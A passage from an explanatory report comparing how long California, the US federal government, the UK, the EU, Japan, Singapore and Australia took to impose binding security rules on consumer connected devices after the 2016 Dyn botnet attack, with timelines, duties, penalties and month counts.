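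This time it did not save the bill. The Senate had passed it 30–8 on 27 May, and two Assembly committees approved it in June, according to LegiScan's *CA SB898*. On 13 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of bills, decided not to send it to a floor vote. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026), which lists results for hundreds of bills, records "Hold in committee" without giving a reason. The reason may have been industry opposition. It may also have been cost, since the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 898 (Weber Pierson)* (2026) had warned of potentially significant pressure on the courts if the Attorney General brought cases.

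The legislature has since adjourned. This was the second year of a two-year session (Alajaji, 2026, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*), so the bill has lapsed and a legislator would have to introduce a new one. California's device law still contains only the 2018 security duty and has no provision on updates.

### What the federal government did instead

Congress addressed connected-device security through rules on what the federal government buys and uses. Senators first proposed the Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act in August 2017, and it became law on 4 December 2020. The Act told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write security standards for the connected devices that federal agencies use. Since December 2022, an agency generally may not buy or use a device that would stop it from meeting those standards, unless it obtains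 a waiver.

The Act puts a legal duty on agencies but none on companies that sell only to households. A manufacturer that wants government contracts has a reason to improve its products, and might sell the improved version to everyone. But the makers of the cheapest cameras and recorders are probably the least likely to bid for federal contracts. Congress agreed on the problem but still took more than three years to pass this limited measure.

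For consumer devices, the government chose a voluntary label. In March 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, voted to create the US Cyber Trust Mark, a shield logo for wireless consumer devices that meet criteria based on NIST's work. An accredited laboratory tests each product a manufacturer submits, and buyers can scan a code next to the logo for details such as how long the maker will supply updates. The label is meant to help shoppers recognise secure devices. It places no requirements on manufacturers that don't apply, and it gives no reason to choose a secure camera to buyers who don't care whether theirs is used to attack somebody else.

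The programme has also struggled to get going. The White House launched it in January 2025, but that June the FCC opened an inquiry into the Chinese connections of UL Solutions, the testing company it had chosen to run the programme. UL Solutions gave up the role in December 2025. In June 2026, more than two years after the FCC's vote, the programme was still not fully working. The Consumer Technology Association nevertheless complained that the binding state rule in SB 898 would duplicate voluntary federal labels, while describing such systems as "emerging".

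One likely reason no general federal duty exists is that official policy favoured cooperation with industry from the start. The Security Industry Association cited a Department of Commerce paper on the Internet of Things as a call for industry-supported policies instead of regulation. NIST's guidance has kept to that approach. Its April 2026 advice, which the Assembly committee quoted, is that manufacturers "should consider" the cybersecurity of their products.

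Existing agencies also made the gap look smaller than it was. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did with TRENDnet, and other regulators cover products such as medical devices and cars. But the FTC generally works case by case after something has gone wrong, and under its general powers it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. Its enforcement is a poor substitute for a minimum standard that every webcam must meet before sale.

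California's mild law may have reduced the pressure on Congress to pass a stronger national one. Manufacturers have little reason to build a separate, less secure model for the other states, and Jackson expected the standard to affect products sold across the country. Businesses often ask for a federal law when states impose conflicting requirements, but Oregon's law was nearly a copy of California's and created hardly any conflict.

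## Why did the United Kingdom need more than five years to turn a voluntary code into law?

British officials began looking at device security in December 2016 or January 2017 (government accounts differ), at about the same time as legislators in California. On 7 March 2018, ministers published the results in the *Secure by Design* report. Its main proposal was a draft code of practice with thirteen voluntary steps for manufacturers. The final version came out on 14 October 2018, about two weeks after Governor Brown signed California's SB 327. That law's requirements took effect 15 months after he signed it, while the British requirements took effect on 29 April 2024, five and a half years after the code.

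| Date | Step | Months since previous step (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March 2018 | Report with draft code | |
| 14 October 2018 | Final Code of Practice | 7 |
| 1 May 2019 | Consultation on making parts of the code law | 7 |
| 27 January 2020 | Decision to legislate on three points | 9 |
| 16 July 2020 | Call for views on detailed proposals | 6 |
| 21 April 2021 | Final policy, with laptops and PCs left out | 9 |
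| 24 November 2021 | Bill introduced in Parliament | 7 |
| 6 December 2022 | Royal Assent (the bill becomes an Act) | 12 |
| 14 September 2023 | Minister signs the detailed regulations | 9 |
| 29 April 2024 | Duties apply | 7 |

Most of the delay came before Parliament had a bill to consider. The first binding duties applied 66 months after the final code was published. Ministers introduced a bill after 37 months, Parliament passed it 12 months later, and the duties took effect 17 months after that.

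### A brief trial of persuasion

In the 2018 report, the UK government said it preferred a market solution but warned that it would look to make the guidelines compulsory if manufacturers did not change quickly. Officials had also considered a campaign to change owners' habits but decided against it, partly because flaws in the products caused some of the bad habits.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) gives priority to the first three of its 13 guidelines, on default passwords, a way for outsiders to report flaws, and software updates. Under the other ten, companies should store logins securely, encrypt sensitive data in transit, close unused ways into a device, check that nobody has altered its software, protect personal data, keep products working through outages, watch usage data for signs of attack, let owners delete their data, make installation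 easy, and check the data a device receives. Nearly all the guidelines were advice, but the one on personal data restated existing law.

DCMS opened its consultation on compulsory rules six and a half months after the final code came out. That was a short trial of the voluntary approach, since the manufacturers DCMS later surveyed redesigned even their packaging only every 30 months on average.

The evidence that persuasion had failed was also thin. The main figure in DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020) is that over 90% of 331 manufacturers supplying the UK lacked an adequate programme for handling reports of flaws. But reviewers collected it in 2018, so it mostly describes the market before firms could have responded to the code published that October. According to Hansard (2020), the official record of Parliament, a minister reported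 that poor practices remained commonplace, and a minister repeated this to Parliament in almost the same words in April 2021. Neither statement compares practices before and after the code.

Ministers had a better argument for legislation because an attack launched through a company's cameras cost that company almost nothing, and a voluntary code did not change that. In 2016 the government had also set a target for most new online products and services to be "secure by default" by 2021. In the *Government response to the call for views* (2021), ministers conceded that parts of the industry were still using universal default passwords.

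Waiting for companies to follow the code voluntarily accounts for about six months of the delay, or fourteen months if counted from the draft code. Most of the rest came after ministers began preparing a law.

### Three years from code to bill

DCMS's *Consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals regarding consumer Internet of Things* (2019) set out three options. Under Option A, which DCMS preferred, shops could sell only products with a security label. Under Option B, they could sell only products that met the code's first three guidelines. Under Option C, they could sell only products with a label showing compliance with all thirteen.

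Several respondents disliked the label because it could be negative, which meant a shop could go on selling an insecure camera as long as the label disclosed its faults. Others doubted that manufacturers would put a negative label on their own products, or that retailers could check a positive one. In January 2020 DCMS dropped the label, including a voluntary version it had meant to launch in 2019, and chose to base the law on the first three guidelines. The consultation improved the policy here, because a label, like the US Cyber Trust Mark, works only on buyers who care about security.

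The consultations were short, but DCMS was slow to answer them. The 2019 consultation ran for five weeks and drew 60 written responses, which DCMS took almost eight months to answer. It then took seven and a half months to answer the 110 responses to its 2020 call for views. The pandemic probably slowed the second reply, though not the first.

The second round of consultation covered the same three requirements and added draft wording, a list of products, duties for shops and possible penalties. A law needed those details, but DCMS could have asked about many of them in 2019.

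Officials were also waiting for a technical standard. ETSI, a European standards body, published a specification based on the British code in February 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. In 2021, ministers argued that it was time to enforce the standards now that countries had accepted them. Some delay was reasonable, since most of these devices come from abroad and manufacturers would rather meet one shared specification than a separate British one. But this does not explain the year and a half between the European standard and the bill.

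The second round also narrowed the law. In July 2020 the government proposed to include laptops and PCs, partly because it thought they already met the requirements. Of the 53 people and organisations that answered the question on laptops, 62% agreed and 30% disagreed, though the government had warned that its respondents might not represent the wider public. It kept smartphones in the law but left out laptops and PCs, accepting that sellers often assemble them to order, which makes it harder to establish who must ensure that the finished machine complies. The decision left millions of household machines outside the rules.

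Ministers said in 2019, and again in April 2021, that they would legislate when parliamentary time allowed. They introduced the bill seven months later. It combined device security with changes to the rules on telecoms networks, and became the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 (the PSTI Act).

### Seventeen months after Royal Assent

The Act left the three security requirements to regulations, which ministers had the power to make with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. DCMS had wanted this arrangement so that ministers could update the requirements without a new Act, but it added a second round of drafting and approval before anything became binding.

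The government had once planned to move much faster. DCMS's *Proposals for regulating consumer smart product cyber security* (2020) suggested that enforcement could start three months after Royal Assent for the reporting of flaws, six months for information on updates, and nine months for passwords. Instead, all three duties started together, almost 17 months after Royal Assent.

Research that DCMS commissioned with 22 manufacturers gives some support for a longer period. Most thought they could set up a way to receive reports of security flaws in under three months. Estimates of the time needed to start stating how long products would receive updates ranged from zero to 30 months, with a majority under 18. Contracts with suppliers outside the UK lasted about 31 months on average. Only one respondent reported making products with a default password. Such passwords were common, so the sample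 probably leaned towards more careful firms.

*PSTI (Product Security) regime*, a slide deck hosted by the International Telecommunication Union, shows that the government started a twelve-month transition on 29 April 2023, when it published the draft regulations. Manufacturers had the signed text for only the last seven and a half months of the transition. But they had known the substance since May 2019, so few could claim to be surprised.

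### What the government expected to pay and gain

Manufacturers in the DCMS research expected to spend an average of 15.2 person-days reading the rules, with answers ranging from a few hours for one executive to more than three months for a whole business. Redesign, packaging and record-keeping add further direct costs, and some respondents to the 2020 call for views warned that shops might be left with stock they could no longer sell.

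Many of the 22 respondents who commented on the 2019 impact assessment thought it left out some costs, and several thought the estimate for businesses was too low. They supplied very little evidence for alternative figures. Some expected small firms to suffer most, while others thought small firms could comply cheaply if they had enough time.

The benefits were harder to estimate. Any total for avoided harm depends heavily on what a breach costs the average British consumer and how far each guideline would reduce breaches. DCMS asked respondents for both numbers in 2019, so it probably lacked good estimates of its own.

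Ministers also expected the law to increase sales. In a study that DCMS commissioned, 28% of respondents gave security concerns as the reason they did not plan to buy a connected device in the next year. But in the earlier survey, most people who gave security a low priority assumed it was already there, and shoppers who already think a product is safe will not buy more of it because a law makes it so. The case for the rules rested more on the low cost of the fixes and the damage that botnets do to third parties than on a precise calculation that benefits would exceed costs.

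### Why only three of the thirteen points

In 2019, DCMS gave three reasons for not making the whole code compulsory. Doing so would burden manufacturers, especially small ones. A shorter list could become law sooner. It would also be easier to enforce, because inspectors could readily tell whether a product meets these requirements, whereas they would struggle to decide whether a device has "minimised" the ways into it. Some of the other guidelines also make no sense for simple products, such as monitoring usage data on a device that collects none.

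The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, also argued that the other requirements would make "minimal difference" if nobody could report flaws and users did not know whether their devices still received updates. The ITU slides reproduce this statement from the impact assessment.

That argument supports the chosen duties but doesn't justify delaying the others. The sixth guideline, on closing unused ports, addresses the kind of open Telnet login that Mirai used. Several respondents in 2019 wanted more of the code to be compulsory, and one feared a race to the bottom in which firms would meet only the three requirements. DCMS replied that it would add requirements in stages.

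Legislators also adopted only part of the code's first three points. The final wording is in the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* regulations, which a minister signed on 14 September 2023.

| Subject | Code of Practice, 2018 | Regulations, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Unique, and not resettable to a universal factory default | Unique to each product or set by the user, and not easily guessable |
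| Reports of flaws | Publish a contact point and act on reports in good time | Publish a contact point and say when the person reporting will hear back |
| Updates | Make software updatable, supply timely updates and state for how long | State for how long |

The password duty is the only one that requires a change to the device itself, and it is stricter than California's. Even a password unique to each device breaks the British rule if it follows a simple sequence, such as "password1" and "password2", or comes from public information. Manufacturers may derive a password from a serial number only if they use sound encryption. The duty does not apply while a device is in its factory state, so a shared login for first set-up appears lawful if the owner then has to replace it.

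The other two duties require manufacturers to publish information. First, a manufacturer must publish a contact point for reports of flaws and say when it will acknowledge a report and send progress updates. It must give anyone this information in English, free of charge and without asking for personal details. It has no deadline for fixing the flaw. Second, it must publish the minimum period for which it will supply security updates, with an end date, in terms a non-specialist can understand. It may extend that period but never shorten it. If it advertises the product on its own website, it must display the period as prominently as the product's main features.

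No rule sets a minimum period for updates. Phil Robinson, a security consultant quoted in IT Pro's *The UK's IoT proposals are riddled with 'astonishing' gaps*, objected that manufacturers could still sell products without committing to support them. He was largely right, although a company that offers only a few months of updates must now tell its customers so.

Other complaints in the same article were weaker. One expert thought the bill left out home routers, but routers are not among the exceptions. Another feared that companies would have to publish flaws before fixing them, but they only have to publish a way to report flaws.

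### Who has to comply

The duties fall mainly on manufacturers. A company that puts its own name on a product made by somebody else counts as a manufacturer, so British law avoids the gap that California left for firms that rebrand finished devices. Importers and distributors, including shops, also have duties, according to the UK government's guidance, *Regulations*. They have to deal with the statement of compliance that must accompany each product, and investigate and act on possible failures. Manufacturers and importers must keep a copy of the statement for ten years, or for the update period if that is longer. The duties on importers and distributors give the regulator somebody in Britain to pursue when the factory is overseas.

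*The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT*, a guide from the technology trade association techUK, explains that the rules cover consumer products that connect to the internet and many that only link to such a product. Apart from most computers, the main exceptions are electric vehicle chargers, medical devices and smart meters, which have their own rules. Devices that people already owned in April 2024 are not covered.

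The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the rules and can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The percentage sets the limit for any company with revenue above £250 million, so the maximum fine is large enough to matter even to the largest electronics firms. OPSS has promised a "pragmatic and proportionate" approach that takes account of how new the law is.

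### Amendments and enterprise devices

Ministers have amended the regulations twice, and neither amendment added a security duty. From 25 February 2025 they exempted cars, motorcycles and farm vehicles, most of which already had to meet cybersecurity rules at least as strict. In December 2025 they let manufacturers use Japan's and Singapore's labelling schemes to show compliance, so exporters do not have to prove the same thing twice.

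DCMS promised in 2019 to add further points from the code "in small steps". More than seven years after the code's publication, the 2023 regulations still contain only the original three duties. Ministers have until April 2029, five years after the regulations took effect, to publish a first full review.

Devices made for organisations rather than households are still outside the Act. The government consulted on these enterprise devices in 2025, and techUK's 2026 summary, *Government responds to the Call for Views on Enterprise Connected Device Security*, describes its plans. Ministers will ask manufacturers to follow a set of principles on the NCSC's website, and will then turn these into a code of practice. They will explore whether a certification scheme is feasible. They will also assess possible regulation, because some respondents wanted the government to do more to make firms take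 part.

For now, these devices remain under voluntary measures. Ministers are starting with a code, as they did in 2018, and a law may follow. They now have a working regime to copy, which should save time. But if they took as long as they did with consumer products, a code published at the end of 2026 would become binding in the middle of 2032.

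## Why do the European Union's full device rules apply only from December 2027?

When the British duties took effect in April 2024, no general device security rule yet applied in the European Union (EU), although its institutions had been working on two. The first added security duties to an existing law on wireless products and started on 1 August 2025, a year later than planned. The second, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most connected hardware and software, and its main duties start on 11 December 2027. Legislators took 27 months to turn the proposal into law, then gave manufacturers another 36 months to comply.

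### Security duties for wireless products

The EU had a suitable law before Mirai existed. The Radio Equipment Directive of April 2014 sets the conditions for selling wireless products in the EU. Three of them concern security: protection of networks, protection of personal data and privacy, and protection from fraud. But these three apply only to the kinds of equipment that the European Commission, the EU's executive, lists in a delegated act. This is a supplementary rule that the Commission can make without a new law. It adopted the act on 29 October 2021, seven and a half years after the directive and five years after the Dyn attack, and gave manufacturers until 1 August 2024 to comply.

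These conditions are too broad for an engineer to build from, so the detail comes from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A manufacturer that follows one can assess its own product, and an outside assessor can use it as a benchmark. In August 2022 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and Cenelec, to write standards on the three conditions by 30 September 2023. Nobody had written harmonised standards on these subjects for such equipment before, and the two bodies asked for at least nine more months. The extension would have left manufacturers about a month between the finished standards and the starting date, so in July 2023 the Commission postponed the start to 1 August 2025.

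The Commission attributed the postponement to the complexity of the work, in the memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.7.2023 amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2023). But it had also taken more than nine months after adopting the original act to ask for the standards, about as long as the extension that CEN and Cenelec wanted. An earlier request might have made the postponement unnecessary.

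Industry had pressed for the delay. Euralarm, a trade body for security and fire safety firms, argued that the 2024 date would keep many existing and new products off the market, according to Euro Security's *Euralarm calls for postponement of the applicability date of the RED DA* (2023). Of the 45 replies to the Commission's consultation, 36 came from industry and two from consumer associations. Some respondents wanted manufacturers to improve security urgently, and some testing laboratories said they were ready. The Commission answered that manufacturers were free to comply early, but a company that saves money by leaving security out has no reason to start a year before it must.

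These duties cover only products that use radio, so they don't apply to a video recorder that connects by cable. The Commission will repeal the delegated act from 11 December 2027, the day the Cyber Resilience Act takes over, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025). By then, the wireless rules will have applied for a little over two years.

### From announcement to adoption

National governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, called for security requirements for connected devices on 2 December 2020. The Commission announced the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2021 and published its proposal in September 2022.

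| Date | Step | Months since previous step (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2020 | Council calls for requirements | |
| September 2021 | Commission announces the Act | 9 |
| 15 September 2022 | Commission publishes its proposal | 12 |
| 12 March 2024 | Parliament approves the text | 18 |
| 10 October 2024 | Council adopts it | 7 |
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force | 2 |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on assessment bodies apply | 18 |
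| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties apply | 3 |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties apply | 15 |

One issue debated in the 18 months before Parliament's vote was open-source software, which anyone may use, change and share. Manufacturers build it into many products, but much of it comes from volunteers and non-profit foundations. The Commission's proposal exempted open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Foundations objected that "commercial" was too vague, and that a volunteer project that accepted donations or charged for support might be treated as a "manufacturer" and face the paperwork and fines that this involved.

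The recitals of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) explain in more detail which open-source software the Act covers. Open-source software falls under the Act only if its supplier makes money from it. Donations do not make a project commercial if it does not intend to make a profit. Funding from a manufacturer or a regular release schedule does not make a project commercial either. People who only contribute code to somebody else's project have no duties under the Act. Legislators also created a category called the open-source software steward, for organisations such as foundations that support software which companies use. Stewards have lighter duties, and authorities cannot fine them.

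The change probably improved the law, because the main duties now fall on the company that sells a camera rather than on whoever wrote a free component inside it. It is hard to tell how much time the dispute took, since negotiators dealt with it alongside the rest of the proposal.

The seven months between the two votes are easier to explain, because the delay was largely procedural. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and had to issue a corrected version on 17 September, according to the European Parliament's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). The Council adopted the Act three weeks later. Lawyers and translators normally check an EU law in all 24 languages before final adoption. The European elections in June probably slowed the process too.

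The single market also explains why one slow law had to cover every member state. Products move freely between member states, and the Act's recitals describe the earlier mix of national and EU measures as a "legislative patchwork". A member state cannot set additional security requirements for the sale of products the Act covers, though its government can demand more of the devices it buys for itself.

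### What manufacturers will have to do

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect directly or indirectly to a device or network. These include the laptops that Britain left out of its law and the office equipment that Britain still covers only with voluntary measures. The Act also covers a manufacturer's cloud service if the product needs it to work, such as one that lets an owner control a heater from a phone.

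A manufacturer must not put a product on the market with known exploitable flaws. The product must have secure default settings and protect the data it stores and sends. After the sale, the manufacturer must keep track of the product's software components, fix flaws promptly and supply free security updates. This support period must usually be at least five years (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). The five-year period goes furthest beyond the other laws, since neither California nor Britain sets a minimum support period. If manufacturers choose periods that are too short, the Commission can set a minimum for a whole product category.

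Before selling a product, the manufacturer must also compile a file showing how it complies, including an assessment of the security risks, test reports, a list of software components and the reasons for the length of the support period. The manufacturer signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, and keeps the file for ten years or the support period, whichever is longer. Who checks the product depends on its class.

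| Class | Examples | Check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Smart light bulbs, most apps | Manufacturer's own assessment |
| Important, class I | Routers, security cameras, smart locks, baby monitors, talking toys, health trackers, operating systems, password managers | Own assessment if the manufacturer fully follows an approved standard, otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant chips | Outside body |
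| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | Outside body, or an EU security certificate if the Commission makes one compulsory |

Class I includes the devices that caused most of the trouble up to 2016, such as the home cameras that strangers watched through and the routers that ran Carna and Mirai. It also includes internet-connected toys that talk or film, like the doll that prompted California's bill.

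In the usual outside check, the manufacturer sends its file to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved. The body examines the design and sample parts, runs tests and issues a certificate. It then periodically audits how the manufacturer handles flaws, and the manufacturer must report later design changes. This is far more demanding than the British rules, under which a manufacturer draws up its own statement of compliance.

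As in Britain, a company that sells a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer even if another firm made it. Importers and distributors have to check what they sell. Authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for breaching the main duties. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for lesser breaches, and €5 million or 1% for misleading an authority. For the largest companies, these limits are lower than Britain's 4%, so a firm with revenue of €10 billion would face at most €250 million from one EU authority, compared with the equivalent of €400 million in Britain. But EU authorities can also order a product off the market or recall it, and consumer organisations will be able to bring collective lawsuits, which California's law does not allow.

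### Why the transition takes three years

California gave manufacturers 15 months after the governor signed its law, and Britain gave them almost 17 after Royal Assent. The EU's Act allows 36 months, which its recitals justify only by the need for "sufficient time to adapt". The longer period is partly due to the law's breadth. Changing a factory password is a small job, but manufacturers must also assess the risks of almost every product they sell and plan years of updates for it, which takes much longer.

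The EU also had more to prepare than Britain did. Legislators wrote the requirements as technology-neutral goals so that they would not quickly become obsolete. For example, the Act requires manufacturers to protect data with "state of the art" methods but names no encryption algorithm. As with the radio rules, standards have to supply the detail, and they were still unfinished in the second half of 2026. ETSI, which had turned the British code into a European standard, was only beginning the approval of 17 standards for the Act in August, according to *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026). That was less than 16 months before the main duties start.

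Late standards would do the most harm in class I. Without an approved standard for smart locks, for example, every maker of smart locks would need an outside body to assess its product. But member states could not designate the authorities that approve those bodies until 11 June 2026, and the Commission aims to have enough bodies by 11 December 2026. If both standards and bodies were in short supply, some makers of compliant cameras and routers would be unable to prove compliance in time.

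CircleID's opinion piece *Unfolding Forensics of a Lawfare Train Wreck* argues that the Act's obligations are so broad that it may be hard to enforce. This is a prediction, because no authority has yet tried to enforce the main duties. But the Act's breadth has certainly delayed its application. A ban on shared factory passwords needed no new research, because ETSI had published a standard covering it in 2020. Legislators could have applied a few simple duties early and left the rest until 2027. The wireless rules do some of this. A longer list of early duties would have made some manufacturers redesign their products twice, but owners would have had safer devices sooner.

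The 2027 date could still move. The Commission postponed the EU's wireless rules about a year before they were due to start, and the equivalent point for the Cyber Resilience Act is December 2026. The EU has also postponed parts of its AI Act. However, the Commission could change the date of the wireless rules with another delegated act, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act's date is in the law itself, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend it. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, dated 27 July 2026, restated the date of 11 December 2027. The guidance, which includes 67 worked examples, came out more than 19 months after the Act entered into force, so small firms that were waiting for it had less time to prepare.

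### Products sold before the deadline

The Act's main duties do not apply to products that manufacturers put on the EU market before 11 December 2027, unless somebody substantially modifies them after that date. EU product law applies this test to each unit, not each model, so a manufacturer cannot keep supplying new units of an old design indefinitely. But a camera that reaches the market in November 2027 does not have to meet the design rules, and its owner has no right under the Act to five years of updates. If it stays in use for a decade, as Schneier expected of video recorders, it will still be on a network in 2037.

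The reporting duties are the exception, and have applied since 11 September 2026 to all products within the scope of the Act, including those sold years earlier. In *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Irish cybersecurity authority NCSC Ireland describes older products as covered if they are "currently available on the EU market", but the Act has no such condition. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in its own *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, advises manufacturers to include unsupported versions that people still use, a reading closer to the text.

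Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it without the system owner's permission. One example of a severe incident is malicious code in an official update. Manufacturers do not have to report flaws that nobody has yet exploited.

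| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

The clock starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. Draft Commission guidance from March 2026 defines awareness as having a reasonable degree of certainty, so an unconfirmed customer email does not start the clock, but a company cannot wait until its investigation is complete. Manufacturers do not have to report exploitation they knew about before 11 September 2026.

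The final report on an exploited flaw is due only once a fix is available, so a company that never repairs an old camera never has to file one. The Act does not oblige it to repair a camera sold before December 2027. Owners may benefit more from the manufacturer's duty to inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer fails to do so in time, a national response team can.

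The reporting duties also started before the Act's fines. Only the reporting article and the chapter on assessment bodies apply early, and the article on penalties applies from 11 December 2027. For the 15 months in between, a manufacturer that fails to report breaks EU law but faces no fine under the Act. Even after that, micro and small enterprises cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

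### The reporting platform

Manufacturers send their reports through the Single Reporting Platform, a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to one national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its decisions about product security. That team passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is available. ENISA receives a copy at the same time, unless the manufacturer marks the case as exceptional. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that a team may also delay passing a report on for security reasons. A widely shared report about an unpatched flaw could help attackers.

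ENISA opened the platform on 11 September 2026, the day the duty began. It was not live at the end of June, and testing continued over the summer, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* web page on reporting. Brombach (2026) wrote in *CRA Reporting*, a post for the security firm Compass Security, that it was still unavailable on 3 September. ENISA published the address on 10 September. Manufacturers could prepare their own procedures, but they could not get used to the live system before the 24-hour deadline applied to them.

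Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported that companies using the platform's first version had to type each notification into a web form, because their own systems could not submit reports automatically. The site was only in English. Voluntary reports, such as those of near misses, had to wait for a later phase, and open-source stewards do not have to report until December 2027. A company that chose the wrong national team might have to submit its notification again.

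The form also had no field for when a manufacturer became aware of a flaw, according to *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. Both early deadlines run from that moment, so a national team could not tell from the form alone whether a report was late. The omission matters less while there are no fines, but it would make the deadlines hard to enforce if it lasted beyond 2027.

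ENISA does not seem to have published a count of notifications by early December 2026, so nobody outside the authorities knows how many manufacturers are complying. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that few flaws are under attack or that few companies are looking for them.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would have ENISA build on the platform to run a single entry point for incident reports under several laws. At present a manufacturer whose hacked camera leaks personal data may have to notify a data protection authority separately, with a different form and deadline. By 11 September 2028 the Commission must report to Parliament and the Council on how well the platform works, and by 11 December 2030 it must report on the whole Act.

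## How long was the delay, and is it typical of other technologies?

California's device law took effect a little over three years after the Dyn attack, and the EU's main duties will apply a little over eleven years after it. The dates for binding rules in Japan, Singapore and Australia fall between those two.

### Three smaller regimes

Japan moved almost as fast as California and did not need a new statute. Its Telecommunications Business Act already required equipment that connects to a carrier's network to meet technical standards, and registered bodies certified it. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications added a security standard on 1 March 2019, with effect from 1 April 2020. *Present and Future Issue regarding Technical Regulations Conformity Certification System* (Ishihara, 2021), a ministry official's presentation, attributes the change to owners leaving the factory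 login in place, which made their devices easy to take over for flooding attacks.

The standard covers devices that connect directly to the network and have communication settings that can be changed from outside, such as routers and webcams. It excludes PCs and smartphones. It also excludes refrigerators, air conditioners and other appliances that reach the internet only through an approved device such as a router, according to draft guidelines from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (*電気通信事業法に基づく端末機器の基準認証に関するガイドライン*, 2019). A covered device must control access to its settings. It must either prompt the owner to change the factory login or come with a login unique to that unit, and a sentence in the manual does not count as a prompt. The owner must be able to update its software, which California does not require. The device must also keep its new password and updates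 after a power cut.

The password rule turned out to be weak, because an owner could ignore the prompt and a one-character password satisfied the standard. The ministry conceded both points in *端末設備等規則の一部改正について* (2026), published in April 2026, six years after the first version took effect and after certified devices had appeared in a national scan for vulnerable equipment. It proposed requiring owners to change the factory login to something outsiders cannot easily guess, and manufacturers to switch off interfaces the product does not need.

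Singapore regulated only home routers. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's telecoms and media regulator, announced its plan in March 2020, published the requirements on 12 October and applied them to new models from 13 April 2021. IMDA (2020) gave shops until 12 October 2021 to sell models it had already approved. After vendors asked for more time, it moved that deadline to 1 May 2022, according to *IMDA extend IMDA TS RG-SEC deadline for residential gateways* (2021), by the consultancy Eleos Compliance. The current version, IMDA's *Security Requirements for Residential Gateways* (2026), is far more specific than any of the larger laws. A router may accept only passwords of at least ten characters, with at least three of four character types and no character repeated consecutively, and must block an account after a fixed number of failed logins.

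Australia's Parliament passed the Cyber Security Act in November 2024, and the minister's detailed rules, the Australian Government's *Cyber Security (Security Standards for Smart Devices) Rules 2025* (2025), followed on 4 March 2025. They cover consumer devices made on or after 4 March 2026. Manufacturers have the same three duties as in Britain, on passwords, reports of flaws and the end date for updates. Australia left out smartphones and tablets as well as laptops, so its rules cover somewhat less than Britain's. Enforcement also looks gentler. *Security standards for smart devices*, a factsheet from the Department of Home Affairs, lists the steps as encouragement, a compliance notice, a stop notice and then a recall notice. A company that ignores the recall notice may be named on the department's website.

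### Counting the months

The delays below are counted from the three starting dates established earlier. Mass deployment is dated only to 2012, so its count starts on 1 January of that year. The first documented warning was the Carna announcement of 17 March 2013, and the first large harm was the Dyn attack of 21 October 2016.

Each delay runs from the Dyn attack on 21 October 2016 and is measured in whole calendar months, plus one if more than 15 days are left over. The British duties applied on 29 April 2024, 90 months and 8 days after the attack, which rounds to 90 months, or seven and a half years. The EU's main duties apply from 11 December 2027, 133 months and 20 days after the attack, which rounds to 134 months.

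In the last three columns, the first number is months to enactment and the second is months to application.

| Rule | Enacted | Applied | From deployment | From first warning | From first large harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 327 | 28 Sept 2018 | 1 Jan 2020 | 81 / 96 | 66 / 81 | 23 / 38 |
| Japan, terminal equipment | 1 Mar 2019 | 1 Apr 2020 | 86 / 99 | 71 / 84 | 28 / 41 |
| Singapore, routers | 12 Oct 2020 | 13 Apr 2021 | 105 / 111 | 91 / 97 | 48 / 54 |
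| UK, PSTI Act | 6 Dec 2022 | 29 Apr 2024 | 131 / 148 | 117 / 133 | 73 / 90 |
| EU, radio rules | 29 Oct 2021 | 1 Aug 2025 | 118 / 163 | 103 / 148 | 60 / 105 |
| Australia, smart devices | 29 Nov 2024 | 4 Mar 2026 | 155 / 170 | 140 / 155 | 97 / 112 |
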